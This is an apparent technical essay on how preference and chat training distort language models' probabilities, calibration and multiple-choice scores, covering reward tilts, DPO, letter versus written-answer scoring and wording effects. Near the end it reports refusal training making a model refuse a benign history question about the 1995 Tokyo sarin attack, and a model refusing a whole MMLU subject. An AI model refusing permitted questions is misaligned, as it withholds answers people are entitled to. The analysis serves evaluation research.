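The larger the base model's margin for an answer, the larger the reward advantage needed to reverse it. Sanchez's Qwen base model favoured the neutral statement about Tiananmen Square by a log-probability margin of 17.96, so reversing that preference would take a reward advantage of about 18β. If the base model favours an answer by only 55% to 45%, an advantage of about 0.2β is enough. Preference training should therefore do the most damage to test scores on questions where the base model only narrowly favoured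 the correct answer.

The condition is stated in units of β, and β can be small. Training on preferences usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends on their reward gap d and equals 1/(1 + exp(−d)). A gap of 0 means an even split, and a gap of 1 means that the rater prefers the better response 73% of the time. With this model, one can work out how lopsided the raters' choices must be for "I have no comment" to overcome its 6-to-1 disadvantage:

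| β | Reward gap needed | Share of raters who must prefer "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.79 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 54.5% |

When β is 0.1, a slight majority of raters is enough to reverse an option's clear lead in probability. Xie and colleagues concentrate on small values of β because these let the model move meaningfully away from its starting point, which is also why a slight majority can have this effect. The reversal can happen even when raters don't dislike the truth, if slightly more than half of them find a cautious reply more suitable.

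### Reading the reward back from the probabilities

The formula also works in reverse. Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, write it as

r(y) = β ln( t(y) / b(y) ) + β ln Z

The last term is the same for every response to a given question, so the logarithm of the ratio of tuned to base probability equals the reward, in units of β, up to a constant. The constant cancels when one compares two options. In the three-option example, the log-ratios are −0.78 for the true answer, −0.58 for the false one and 1.72 for "I have no comment". Adding ln Z, which is 0.78, recovers the rewards of 0, 0.2 and 2.5.

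The true answer's log-ratio is negative even though raters did not mark it down. It lost more than half its probability only because the other options gained. A fall in an option's probability therefore does not show that training penalized it. To use an option's log-ratio as a diagnostic, a tester has to compare it with those of the other options.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular training method, is based on this relation. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the language model against a reward model. DPO needs no reward model because it replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the log-ratio multiplied by β. It adjusts the language model until the model's log-ratios predict which of two responses people preferred.

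Yu and colleagues apply the relation without any training. They add a line to the prompt listing attributes such as "concise" or "direct", compute the log-ratio between the probabilities with and without that line, and treat it as the reward the line implies. Because one can calculate a log-ratio for any two sets of probabilities, it doesn't prove that a reward caused the change. It is the reward that would have produced the change if the formula held.

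### Token by token

Raters judge whole responses, but the network assigns probabilities one token at a time, and letter scoring looks at a single token. Xie and colleagues treat writing as a series of actions, each of which adds a token to the text so far. The divergence penalty for the whole response is then the sum of the penalties at each token. The optimum for a token a after a text s follows from the formula for whole responses:

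t(a | s) = b(a | s) exp( ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) / β )

Q(s, a) is the value of writing token a. It equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) over every way the base model might finish the response, weighted by the base probabilities. V(s) is the same quantity before the choice of token. The log-ratio at a token therefore reflects the expected later reward, with extra weight on the endings with the highest reward.

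Suppose someone asks whether a herbal remedy has side effects, and two likely replies start with "It". After "It", the base model gives a probability of 0.70 to "can damage the liver", which has a reward of 0, and 0.30 to "affects everyone differently", which has a reward of 2.5β. The average of exp(r/β) is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 12.18, or 4.35. The value of writing "It" is β times the logarithm of that average, or 1.47β, well above the plain average reward of 0.75β. Training therefore raises the probability of "It" more than fourfold relative to that of an opening word whose endings all have zero reward. But the probability of the liver warning after "It" falls from 0.70 to 0.16.

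A tester who scored only the first token would conclude that the training had favoured the warning. Letter scoring can produce the same error. The probability of "B" as the first token is the total probability of all replies that begin with it, including those that go on to explain, hedge or add a caution. How far training moves this probability depends on how raters judged those longer replies, which may have little to do with whether option B is right. If training changes the probabilities of all four letters by the same factor, the comparison between them is unaffected. But if raters tended to mark down the kind of reply that follows one of the letters, that letter becomes less probable relative to the others, even though no rater saw a multiple-choice question.

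### Where the formula is only approximate

The formula describes the best solution for each question separately. No real training run reaches it, because one network handles all questions, developers stop after a limited number of updates, and the preference data contains few of the questions in any factual test. The tilt on a test question is therefore mostly a side effect of what the network learned from other responses.

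Training also struggles to reward answers that the starting model hardly ever gives, since raters can only judge what they see. Xie and colleagues study an online form of DPO in which the model repeatedly writes two responses, a rater picks one and the model updates. They prove that, even with only two possible responses, for some starting models the procedure can fail to get close to the optimum for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with 1/β. With β at 0.01, the bound is about 134,000 rounds. This is a worst case, which they chose to show why a method should deliberately look for rare responses. But it means that raters who would reward a true answer may never raise its probability if the model almost never offers it.

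Some training methods have no divergence penalty (β = 0). Their optimum puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward, however unlikely that response was before training. In practice, training stops before reaching this optimum, so the base model's probabilities still affect the result. How much they affect it depends on the number and size of the updates, and an outside tester has no formula for calculating this.

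DPO has its own problems, even though it keeps a tie to the starting model. Yang and colleagues cite work by Fisch and others in which the rewards implied by DPO grow without limit, until even the preferred responses get almost no probability. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, which can grow if the rejected response loses probability faster than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues also argue that DPO gets stuck in a state where its loss keeps falling while the model still favours the response people disliked. That state is possible, but their reason for expecting the model to stay there is weaker. The size of DPO's updates depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point, and it begins at half its maximum whatever the initial gap between the two responses' probabilities.

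The approximation matters most for options that the tuned model would hardly ever write. Raters usually compare complete replies of a sentence or more, and the tuned model may reply with a bare test option such as "Bram Stoker" only once in a million times. If training distorts the ratio between two options that each have a probability of about one in a million, even by a factor of five, the average reward and the penalty scarcely change, so nothing in the training corrects the distortion. The scoring program still ranks the options by that ratio. This is a reason to check the total probability of the listed options before trusting their order. If the total is tiny, the formula gives little guidance about which option should win.

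### GPT-4 before and after tuning

According to the formula, preference training will spoil calibration even if it rewards only true answers, as it did when the probability of the true answer rose from 0.60 to 0.87. The best-known demonstration is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots the model's probabilities for the answer letters on a subset of MMLU against how often those letters were right. The curve for the version trained only to predict text lay close to the diagonal, which marks perfect calibration. After further training, the curve was much further from it.

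Many readers took this as a sign that tuning had made the model less truthful, or had even taught it to lie. Laird, who writes about forecasting, recognised the type of plot forecasters use to judge themselves and at first thought tuning had made GPT-4 a far worse forecaster. He credits comments by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training from human feedback, with clearing up the confusion.

Christiano pointed out that a tuned model's probabilities measure how likely it is to say each answer, which can differ from how likely it takes each answer to be true. If a model takes "A" to be 80% likely and "B" 20% likely, a person who asks it for the answer wants to hear "A" every time, or better still "probably A", rather than "B" one time in five. A base model, suitably prompted, gives its distribution over the answers, or at least over the answers that would appear on the internet. Tuning optimizes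 what the model says for high ratings, so one should expect a tuned model to put all its probability on the best response.

A numerical example of the reward tilt gives the same result. Suppose raters give a reward of 1 to a right answer and 0 to a wrong one. Over all the questions on which the model is 80% sure of "A", "A" earns 0.8 on average and "B" earns 0.2. The reward gap is 0.6, so the tilt multiplies the base ratio of 4 to 1 by exp(0.6/β). With β at one third, the probability of "A" rises from 0.80 to 0.96. With β at 0.1, it rises to 0.9994. The model has learned to give its best guess more consistently, but it has learned nothing new about these questions.

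### The objection about forced factual questions

Others in the exchange were not satisfied. One found it odd that preference training does not act as a proper loss on factual questions. A proper loss rewards a truthful estimate, as the logarithmic loss used to train base models does. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls such losses strictly proper scoring rules. If preference training were also proper, the probability of saying yes would equal the probability that yes is true.

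A related objection concerns questions that allow only "yes" or "no". A speaker says "yes" if it is the best answer to give, and the best answer can differ from the correct one only if something other than truth makes an answer better. A forced choice on a plain factual question leaves no room for tact, detail or hedging, so truth should be the only consideration. A gap between the probability of saying "yes" and the probability that "yes" is correct would then mean that the question was badly worded or that the training had failed to reward factual answers.

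Replying to the worry about proper losses, Christiano agreed that preference training is probably not a proper scoring rule, even for a model that has to state its uncertainty in words, because a learned reward function is poor at quantitative trade-offs. But he thought this had nothing to do with the calibration plot. A tuned model that must say "yes" or "no" will give the more likely answer every time, which looks bad on such a plot.

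Christiano is right about the size of the probabilities. If truth is the only consideration, it determines which answer is best, but it does not make the model give that answer only as often as it is true. The objectors' point matters more for log-likelihood scoring, because the score depends only on which option has the highest probability. If raters reward truth alone, preference training increases the lead of whichever option the model considers most likely, so the test result doesn't change. But truth may well not be the only consideration for a chat model. A listed answer can be blunt, politically awkward or similar to answers that raters marked down elsewhere, and the test format doesn't remove a tendency that the network learned from other conversations.

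Gans gives a formula that shows what happens if other considerations do enter. Suppose a predictor's training weights mistakes about one outcome by w₁ and mistakes about the other by w₀. A predictor that believes the first outcome has probability q will then report

w₁q / ( w₁q + w₀(1 − q) )

With weights of 3 and 1, a belief of 0.40 becomes 0.67. This is equivalent to the two-option reward tilt with a reward gap of β ln 3, about 1.1β. Someone who knows the weights can undo the shift exactly, but a tester normally doesn't know them, and for a chat model they change with the question and the wording. Gans recommends training predictors without preferences and applying the preferences afterwards, and he treats RLHF as a case where developers do the opposite.

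Training can also reward calibration. MIT's *Teaching AI models to say “I'm not sure”* describes RLCR, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model to write a confidence score alongside its answer and rewards it for getting the score right. This meets the objection about proper losses for what the model writes, but it doesn't restore the probabilities of the answer letters. Without such a reward, overconfidence can spread to the written scores. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that RLHF tends to make models overstate the confidence they express in words.

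### What truth-only rewards predict

One participant in the exchange pointed out that, after tuning, GPT-4 was much better calibrated for probabilities between 10% and 40% than for those between 60% and 90%. Christiano's explanation did not seem to cover this difference. If tuning simply exaggerates, why would it spare the lower range?

We can calculate the effect of the reward tilt on MMLU questions because they have four options. Suppose the base model is perfectly calibrated and, after giving one option some probability, splits the rest equally among the other three. Suppose also that raters give a reward of 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, and that β is one third. The tuned probabilities are then as follows.

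| How often the option is right | Probability after tuning | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | −3 |
| 30% | 34% | +4 |
| 40% | 55% | +15 |
| 50% | 73% | +23 |
| 60% | 86% | +26 |
| 80% | 97% | +17 |

An option at 25% does not move, because it is as likely as each of the others and earns the same average reward. Options near 25% barely move. The errors are largest for options that the tuned model puts between roughly 55% and 90%, the range where GPT-4 did badly. The assumptions are crude, and OpenAI has not said what rewards it used, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4's training rewarded truth alone. But sharpening would produce this pattern on a four-option test even if training didn't reward false or evasive answers.

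Other measurements of calibration vary a good deal. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) examined the probabilities of the selected answers on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4's average probability was 0.96, its answers were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. However, a model that gets nearly everything right has little room to be overconfident at 0.96, and this result gives little information about the middle of the range, where the table above has its largest errors. Smaller models can be poorly calibrated. According to *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of about 25% on medical questions after instruction tuning and DPO.

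By 2026 researchers treated the loss of calibration as an established effect. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several earlier studies for it, along with an explanation called preference collapse, in which training on human preferences leads the model to neglect other answers that might be correct and concentrate its probability on one. The reward tilt also concentrates probability on one answer as β becomes small. The same paper notes that instruction-trained models are often better calibrated when they state their confidence in words than when it is read from their probabilities, though the confidence they state still tends to be too high.

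### Fifteen chat models

Badly calibrated probabilities can still help separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, its probabilities don't match how often it is right, but a threshold between the two values separates the groups. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models and found this kind of information in the probabilities of the models that were good at the questions.

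An earlier version of the paper covers 14 models, from Falcon 7B to GPT-4 Turbo. They answered questions from five multiple-choice sets, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and ARC, under two wordings of the instruction, which produced nearly 600,000 responses. Each model wrote its reply by always choosing the most likely token, and a program found the answer letter in the reply and recorded the probability the model had given it. Most of the models were clearly overconfident. More accurate models were not reliably better calibrated, since the correlation between accuracy and calibration error was −0.21, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. This is evidence against the hope that scale will fix poor calibration, at least for the models of that time.

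Plaut and colleagues tested whether the probabilities were still informative by measuring how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 50% means the probabilities are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and 100% means they separate the two perfectly.

| Model | Accuracy | Chance that a right answer has the higher probability |
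|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 57.3% |
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% |

Accuracy and this measure rose together, with a correlation of 0.83. For the ten most accurate models, the probabilities did better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, question set and wording. In one version of the test, a right answer gained one point, a wrong answer lost two, and a model could decline to answer. Plaut and colleagues used only 20 questions with known answers to choose a probability below which each model should decline. Declining on this basis raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 points per 100 questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

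This fits Christiano's account well. In the table of truth-only rewards, a higher base probability always leads to a higher tuned probability. This sharpening ruins calibration but keeps the questions in the same order of confidence, and Plaut and colleagues' measure depends only on that order. They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

The study included no base models. Its comparison with models before tuning relies on earlier work by other researchers, who found base models well calibrated, so it is hard to say how much information the tuning removed. Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo are almost equally accurate, yet their probabilities differ by 14 points in how well they pick out right answers. This difference could come from the tuning or from the underlying models, and there is not enough data to tell which.

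The question sets also matter. School science, everyday scenes and ambiguous pronouns give raters little reason besides correctness to prefer one option to another, so the options' rewards presumably differed little apart from truth. TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, comes closest to an exception, but its average was 66.6%, about the same as for MMLU and HellaSwag. Plaut and colleagues compared a model's confidence across questions and did not check whether tuning had changed the order of the options within a question. On a topic where raters favour a false or evasive answer more strongly than the base model favours the right one, the tuned model can pick the wrong option with high confidence, even if it does well on school science.

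## How trained style shifts the score

Style habits that a chat model learns from raters can change its test score even on topics where no answer is sensitive. In letter scoring, the model has learned to open its replies with something other than a letter, so the program compares the probabilities of letters that the model was unlikely to write. In full-answer scoring, an option gains or loses probability because its wording resembles replies that raters liked or disliked.

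### When the reply does not start with a letter

Suppose a tester asks a chat model which planet is the largest and lists A. Mars, B. Jupiter, C. Venus and D. Earth. The model gives a probability of 0.90 to "The" as the first token, as in "The largest planet is Jupiter", and 0.089 to "Sure" and other openings. The remaining 0.011 is split among the letters, with 0.006 for "A", 0.004 for "B" and 0.0005 each for "C" and "D". The scoring program compares only the letters, so it picks Mars and reports a rescaled confidence of 55%. "A" is ahead because it is also an English word, and some replies would begin "A quick comparison shows". If the tester writes "The answer is" at the start of the assistant's turn, the same model may well put nearly all its probability on "B".

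*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi et al., 2025) distinguishes two faults in first-token scoring. The model's likeliest first token may not be a valid letter, or it may be a letter that does not state a choice, such as the article "A" in "A possible answer could be C".

Chat training can make one opening almost certain. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Google's Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely first token a probability of 0.995 on average, and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. The base model spreads its probability much more evenly. When the researchers forced the chat model to begin with a less likely opening, it solved about as many school mathematics problems as before, so its strong preference for one opening was a habit that had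 little to do with getting the answer right.

### Letter choices against written answers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often the letter with the highest first-token probability matches the option the model chooses in its written reply. They tested six chat models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and three models from Mistral. They used questions from MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a set based on US opinion surveys. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

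They also varied how strictly the prompt fixed the format. The loosest instruction told the model to select one of the listed options. A stricter one added that it should give only a single letter, and another that it should start its answer with a single letter. The last showed a made-up question in the desired layout, ending in "Answer: C". The researchers trained a language model on hand-labelled replies to identify the choice in each written reply. On opinion questions, it agreed with the human labels 99% of the time.

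The MMLU results are for the instruction to give only a single letter:

| Model | Letter and written choice differ | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy by first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

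Letter scoring gave all six models lower scores than their written answers did, and scores fell most for the models with the most mismatches. But the accuracy gap understates how often the two methods disagree. They picked different options for Llama 2 7B on more than half the questions, yet its scores differ by only 6.1 points, because many of those disagreements were between two wrong options or offset each other. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't show that two methods are picking the same answers.

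On the opinion questions, the mismatch for Llama 2 ranged from 66.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, and was partly due to the models refusing some questions. A stricter instruction reduced the mismatch for every model except Mistral 7B v0.2. The made-up example did worse than the instruction to start with a letter for five of the six models. With that example in the prompt, Llama 2 70B's first token favoured "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter. The model had copied the letter from the example, and this effect was far stronger in the first-token probabilities than in its written choices, which were spread more evenly.

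The last words of the prompt probably matter a great deal. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) also compared letter scores with written answers on MMLU, but its prompt for letter scoring ended in "The correct answer is". For the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the two methods agreed on 81.4% of questions, and their accuracies were almost equal, at 41.3% by letter and 40.0% in writing. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the methods most likely agreed more often here because the prompt already supplied the opening words of the answer. The methods often disagreed for small base models too. They agreed on only 25.2% of questions for the first 7B LLaMA, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that chat training caused it.

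### How steady each kind of answer is

*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, used four chat models and MMLU to test whether written answers are more stable than first-token choices when the question changes in ways that should not matter. Google's Gemma 7B had the widest gap between the two scores, with 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. Its first-token choice and written answer differed on 56.8% of questions.

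Part of the reason was that the letter came after the token the program read, because Gemma usually began by repeating the word "Answer:" and Llama 2 always began with a space. Reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2 made the letter choices slightly steadier, but still less steady than the written answers.

The researchers changed letters in the question, swapped letters within words, swapped words, or changed the order of the options. They made four versions of each question for each kind of change and measured how much the answer varied, using entropy, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 2 if it picks each of four options equally often. Changing the order of the options had the largest effect:

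| Model | Choices differ | Entropy, first token | Entropy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The researchers then added three options to each question ("No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know"). For Llama 2 and Gemma, the first-token choice changed on up to nearly 70% of questions, far more than the written answer did. For Mistral, both changed on about a quarter. So it makes little difference which one the tester uses when the two mostly agree. When they differ on half the questions, the written answer was more stable, even after the researchers corrected the first-token choice for a preference for particular letters.

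A model can be steady while giving wrong answers or no answers. Llama 2 7B, for example, refused every question in one MMLU subject, which makes it perfectly steady on that subject. The accuracy figures are therefore better evidence against letter scoring than the steadiness figures, at least for these models.

### Newer models

Chat models released since Llama 2 (2023) and Gemma 7B (early 2024) follow format instructions better, but the fault remains, and its size and even its direction depend on the model. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions. It got 77.2% when it wrote its answer and 75.8% by log-likelihood scoring with a plain-text prompt and five solved examples. Log-likelihood scoring with the chat template, reading the letters at the first position of the reply, gave 21.1%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. The same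 comparison gave a gap of 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6 points for Mistral 7B. Verma did not establish why the gaps differ. One possible reason for Qwen3's gap is that it can open its reply with a block of reasoning instead of a letter.

On a cybersecurity knowledge test, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found that log-probability scores can be lower or higher than scores on written answers. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by log-probability and 85.9% on written answers, while Gemma 4 scored 86.6% by log-probability and only 45.7% on written answers. So a tester can't assume that log-probability scoring always understates a chat model's performance, or correct the score by adding a fixed number of points.

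Cappelletti and colleagues tried a simple repair on eight chat models and 14 multiple-choice tests. They began the model's reply with an answer stem, such as "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and scored the option letters after it. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B's most likely next token was a valid letter on 9.5% of questions without the stem and on 99.3% with it. Its letter-scoring accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, and Gemma 2 9B's rose from 33.9% to 72.1%.

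A stem doesn't always work. With the stem, Microsoft's Phi-4 put a valid letter first on only 41.2% of MMLU questions, up from 10.7%. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) covers a related case, in which the model picks a number and the researchers compute the probability that its reply will contain only a valid number. For chat models this probability ranged from nearly 1 down to 0.002, and for one version of Mistral 7B it was below 0.0001 even though the researchers had written the opening of the reply.

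### When a small share of probability is still informative

When the letters have only a tiny share of the probability, their order may or may not reflect what the model knows. Llama 3.1 8B put a valid letter first on just 2.4% of the questions in SciQ, a science test, yet letter scoring gave it 97.1%. Gemma 2 9B scored 31.8% on the same test, not far above guessing, and 98.3% with a stem. Both models knew the science, but the order of the improbable letters reflected this only for Llama.

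*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split in tests where the options were not letters. In one, a model read a multiple-choice question and a short note, then forecast how many of 100 readers with only that note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Three Qwen3 models usually began by answering the quoted question, so the first token was a letter and the five numbers had almost no probability. For Qwen3-4B, their combined probability was typically about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 produced a forecast that looked normal but was no better than chance at telling which readers would be right. Adding an answer stem made the forecast somewhat informative, but its average squared error was still slightly larger than that of a constant 50% forecast.

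In the other test, a widely used software library prompted each model to say whether its own answer to a question was true, then measured the probability of "True". The Qwen3 models again gave nearly all the probability to other tokens, typically leaving less than one part in ten million for "True" and "False" combined. The probability of "True" was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones on MMLU, and slightly worse than chance on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. But when Guo and colleagues divided it by the total for "True" and "False", a right answer scored higher than a wrong one 66% of the time on MMLU and 86% of the time on TriviaQA. A low total therefore doesn't show that a score is wrong, but it is a reason to check the score against something else, such as the written answers.

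### An answer in the model's own turn

An answer stem puts words in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written them. The placement of a whole candidate answer also matters, because chat models are more confident in text that appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested this on six chat models and their base versions, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

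The researchers first measured the effects of chat training and the chat template separately. On MMLU, chat training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and calibration error by 13.1 points, even when the prompt was plain text. Adding the chat template raised accuracy by a further 1.1 points and calibration error by 2.7. Dropping the template therefore removes only a small part of the overconfidence, because most of it is in the model's weights.

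They then showed the chat models a question with one of its options, placed in either the user's turn or the assistant's, and asked how confident they were that the option was correct. Models were more confident in the same option when it was in the assistant's turn and so appeared to be their own answer. The gap was 16 points when the researchers read the probability of "true", 18 points when the model stated a percentage, and 27 points when it chose a phrase such as "very high". OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed a gap of 8 to 22 points. Since only one option can be right, the confidences for the four options should add up to 100%, but they added up to 135% to 243% for options in the user's turn and 198% to 315% for options in the assistant's.

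This matters to anyone who measures a credence by asking the model whether a statement is true, as Hofweber and colleagues propose. The number is less inflated when the statement is in the user's turn. The experiment doesn't show that ownership changes which option scores highest, because the researchers asked about each option separately and did not compute accuracy.

The confidence a tester reads from a model thus depends on details that developers seldom report. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

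### Wording that raters reward

Full-answer scoring doesn't need the model to start with a letter, but the wording of each option still has a style that can affect its score. Lyu and colleagues cite work by Wu and Aji in which human judges often preferred longer and more fluent replies even when these contained factual errors. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often rate confident replies higher whether or not they are correct. These preferences concern whole replies, but the reward tilt extends them to any text that resembles the rewarded replies, including a test option.

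Take the question of what happens if someone swallows chewing gum. A test writer could word the true option as "It passes through your body" or as "It probably passes through your body". Both state the same fact, but the second hedges. The false option is "It stays in your stomach for seven years". Suppose that raters prefer confident wording by 0.8β. The probabilities are invented:

| Option | Base probability | Reward in units of β | Factor | Product |
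|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, confident | 0.0030 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.0067 |
| True, hedged | 0.0020 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.0020 |
| False, confident | 0.0012 | 0.8 | 2.23 | 0.0027 |

The base model ranks the true option above the false one whichever wording the test uses. After the tilt, the confident true option still scores higher than the false one, 0.0067 to 0.0027, but the hedged true option scores lower, 0.0020 to 0.0027. The raters had no view about chewing gum, and the model learned nothing false. The base model favored the hedged true option by only 5 to 3, and a reward gap of 0.51β is enough to cancel that advantage. If raters had preferred caution, as they might on medical questions, the hedged option's score would have risen, and a hedged false option could have outscored a confident true one.

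A trained preference for long replies affects an option's score only if the program counts the marker that ends a reply. Without the marker, the sum of the option's log-probabilities measures how likely the reply is to begin with that text, whatever comes next. Raters who like long replies make the model less likely to stop after "It passes through your body". If training cuts the probability of stopping there from 0.30 to 0.02 and the program counts the marker, the option's log-probability falls by 2.7. A bare name might lose more than a complete sentence. Formatting habits, such as opening with a heading, tend to lower the probabilities of all the options by the same proportion, which leaves their order unchanged.

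### How much wording matters in practice

The largest comparison suggests that chat training has little net effect on accuracy under likelihood scoring when the options match in form. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 open models on 88,910 questions from ten sets. They had a language model turn each option into a full statement, so that the statements for one question followed the same pattern and had similar lengths. They took the statement with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's answer. Accuracy rose slowly with model size, and base and chat models lay on almost the same curve. When the models wrote their answers instead, accuracy rose steeply with size, and it overtook likelihood scoring at a smaller size for chat models than for base models.

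*Beyond Probabilities* reports a similar contrast on TruthfulQA. The full-answer score of Llama 2 7B was 27.9% for the base model and 27.0% for the chat model, but the written-answer score rose from 21.3% to 60.5%. Written-answer scores did not rise at 13B and 70B, so the jump at 7B may partly reflect how badly the 7B base model wrote out a choice.

Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mostly improves how a model turns its preferences into an answer and does little to the preferences themselves. Their design limits how far this applies to ordinary tests. They scored each statement on its own, without a question before it and outside any assistant's turn, where the trained style shows least. They also matched the statements in form, which removed the differences in wording that the reward tilt acts on. Even when accuracy stays the same, training may change which questions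 the model gets right. They found that the two most likely statements were usually almost tied, so a slight preference for one wording can change which statement scores highest on an individual question.

### Truthfulness scores that reward a change of style

A model can also gain on a truthfulness test by sounding more careful. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, examined methods meant to make a model more truthful by adjusting its probabilities as it writes. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, one trained add-on gave the chat version of Llama 3 8B a 1-point gain in the share of replies that other language models judged both truthful and informative. Comparing replies of similar length cut the gain to half a point, and leaving out refusals turned it into a loss of 2.2 points. All these differences are small enough to be noise, and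 on the full set of 817 questions the add-on scored 2 points below the unmodified model.

The result was clearer for contrastive decoding, which subtracts a weaker model's scores from the main model's. As Sun increased the strength of the subtraction, the share of truthful replies rose from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative ones fell from 76% to 42%. The model became more cautious, and fewer of its replies were both truthful and informative. Some gains remained after the check for style. Asking the model to reason before answering added 12 points, and a version that kept replies to less than half the usual length added 14.

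Sun graded written replies, but the same thing can happen to TruthfulQA's MC2 score. In the smashed mirror example, MC2 was 0.42, with a total probability of 0.005 on the true answers and 0.007 on the false ones. If the list of true answers also includes "I have no comment", with a probability of 0.001, the score becomes 0.46. If raters like such replies and training on their preferences multiplies this probability by 12, the score rises to 0.71 without the model learning anything about mirrors.

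### Checking a score for these effects

For letter scoring, the tester should first compute the total probability of the valid letters on each question, before any rescaling. Guo and colleagues treat a median below one half as a warning. If the median is that low, the tester should read what the model writes from that position, since a low total can come from a conversational opening, a block of reasoning or a missing space. In Guo and colleagues' forecasting test, Mistral 7B's most common first token was a bare space, and Falcon 7B always began with a space or a line break. If a stem raises the total, the tester should repeat the check with the stem and see whether the scores agree better with the written answers.

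Another sign is a score that changes with the format instruction. When Cappelletti and colleagues added a request to answer only with one of the options, Gemma 2 9B's letter score on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 70.2%, while Mistral-Nemo 12B's fell from 65.1% to 58.1%. The request contains no information about any subject, so neither change can reflect knowledge. The order of solved examples can have as large an effect. Verma put the same five examples in five different orders before 1,000 MMLU questions, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. Running a test under two or three instructions takes little compute with letter scoring, and the spread of the results shows how far to trust a difference between two models.

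To check how much trained style affects full-answer scoring, the tester can write two or three versions of every option on a sample of questions, one plain, one hedged and perhaps one longer, and count how often the winning option changes. The base model needs the same test, because rewording changes its winners too. If the winner changes on 12% of questions for the base model and 25% for the chat model, chat training is the likely source of the difference. If the chat model picks the true option in one wording and a false one in another, that question is poor evidence that the model believes the false option.

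## How refusal training shifts the score

Refusal training can move probability to refusal wording that the test does not list, or to a non-committal option such as "I have no comment" if the test lists one. On topics where the developer wants the model to give an approved account, it can also move probability from a true option to a false one. A tester who records only accuracy cannot tell these three shifts apart, and in some cases will not notice any shift.

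### Refusals outside the list

Suppose a history test asks which chemical a religious group released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and lists A. Chlorine, B. Sarin, C. Mustard gas and D. Tear gas. Before refusal training, a model gives B a probability of 0.80, A 0.08, C 0.06 and D 0.02. Afterwards, it treats the question as a request for help with chemical weapons and gives 0.95 to "I", the first word of "I can't help with that". B falls to 0.040, A to 0.004, C to 0.003 and D to 0.001.

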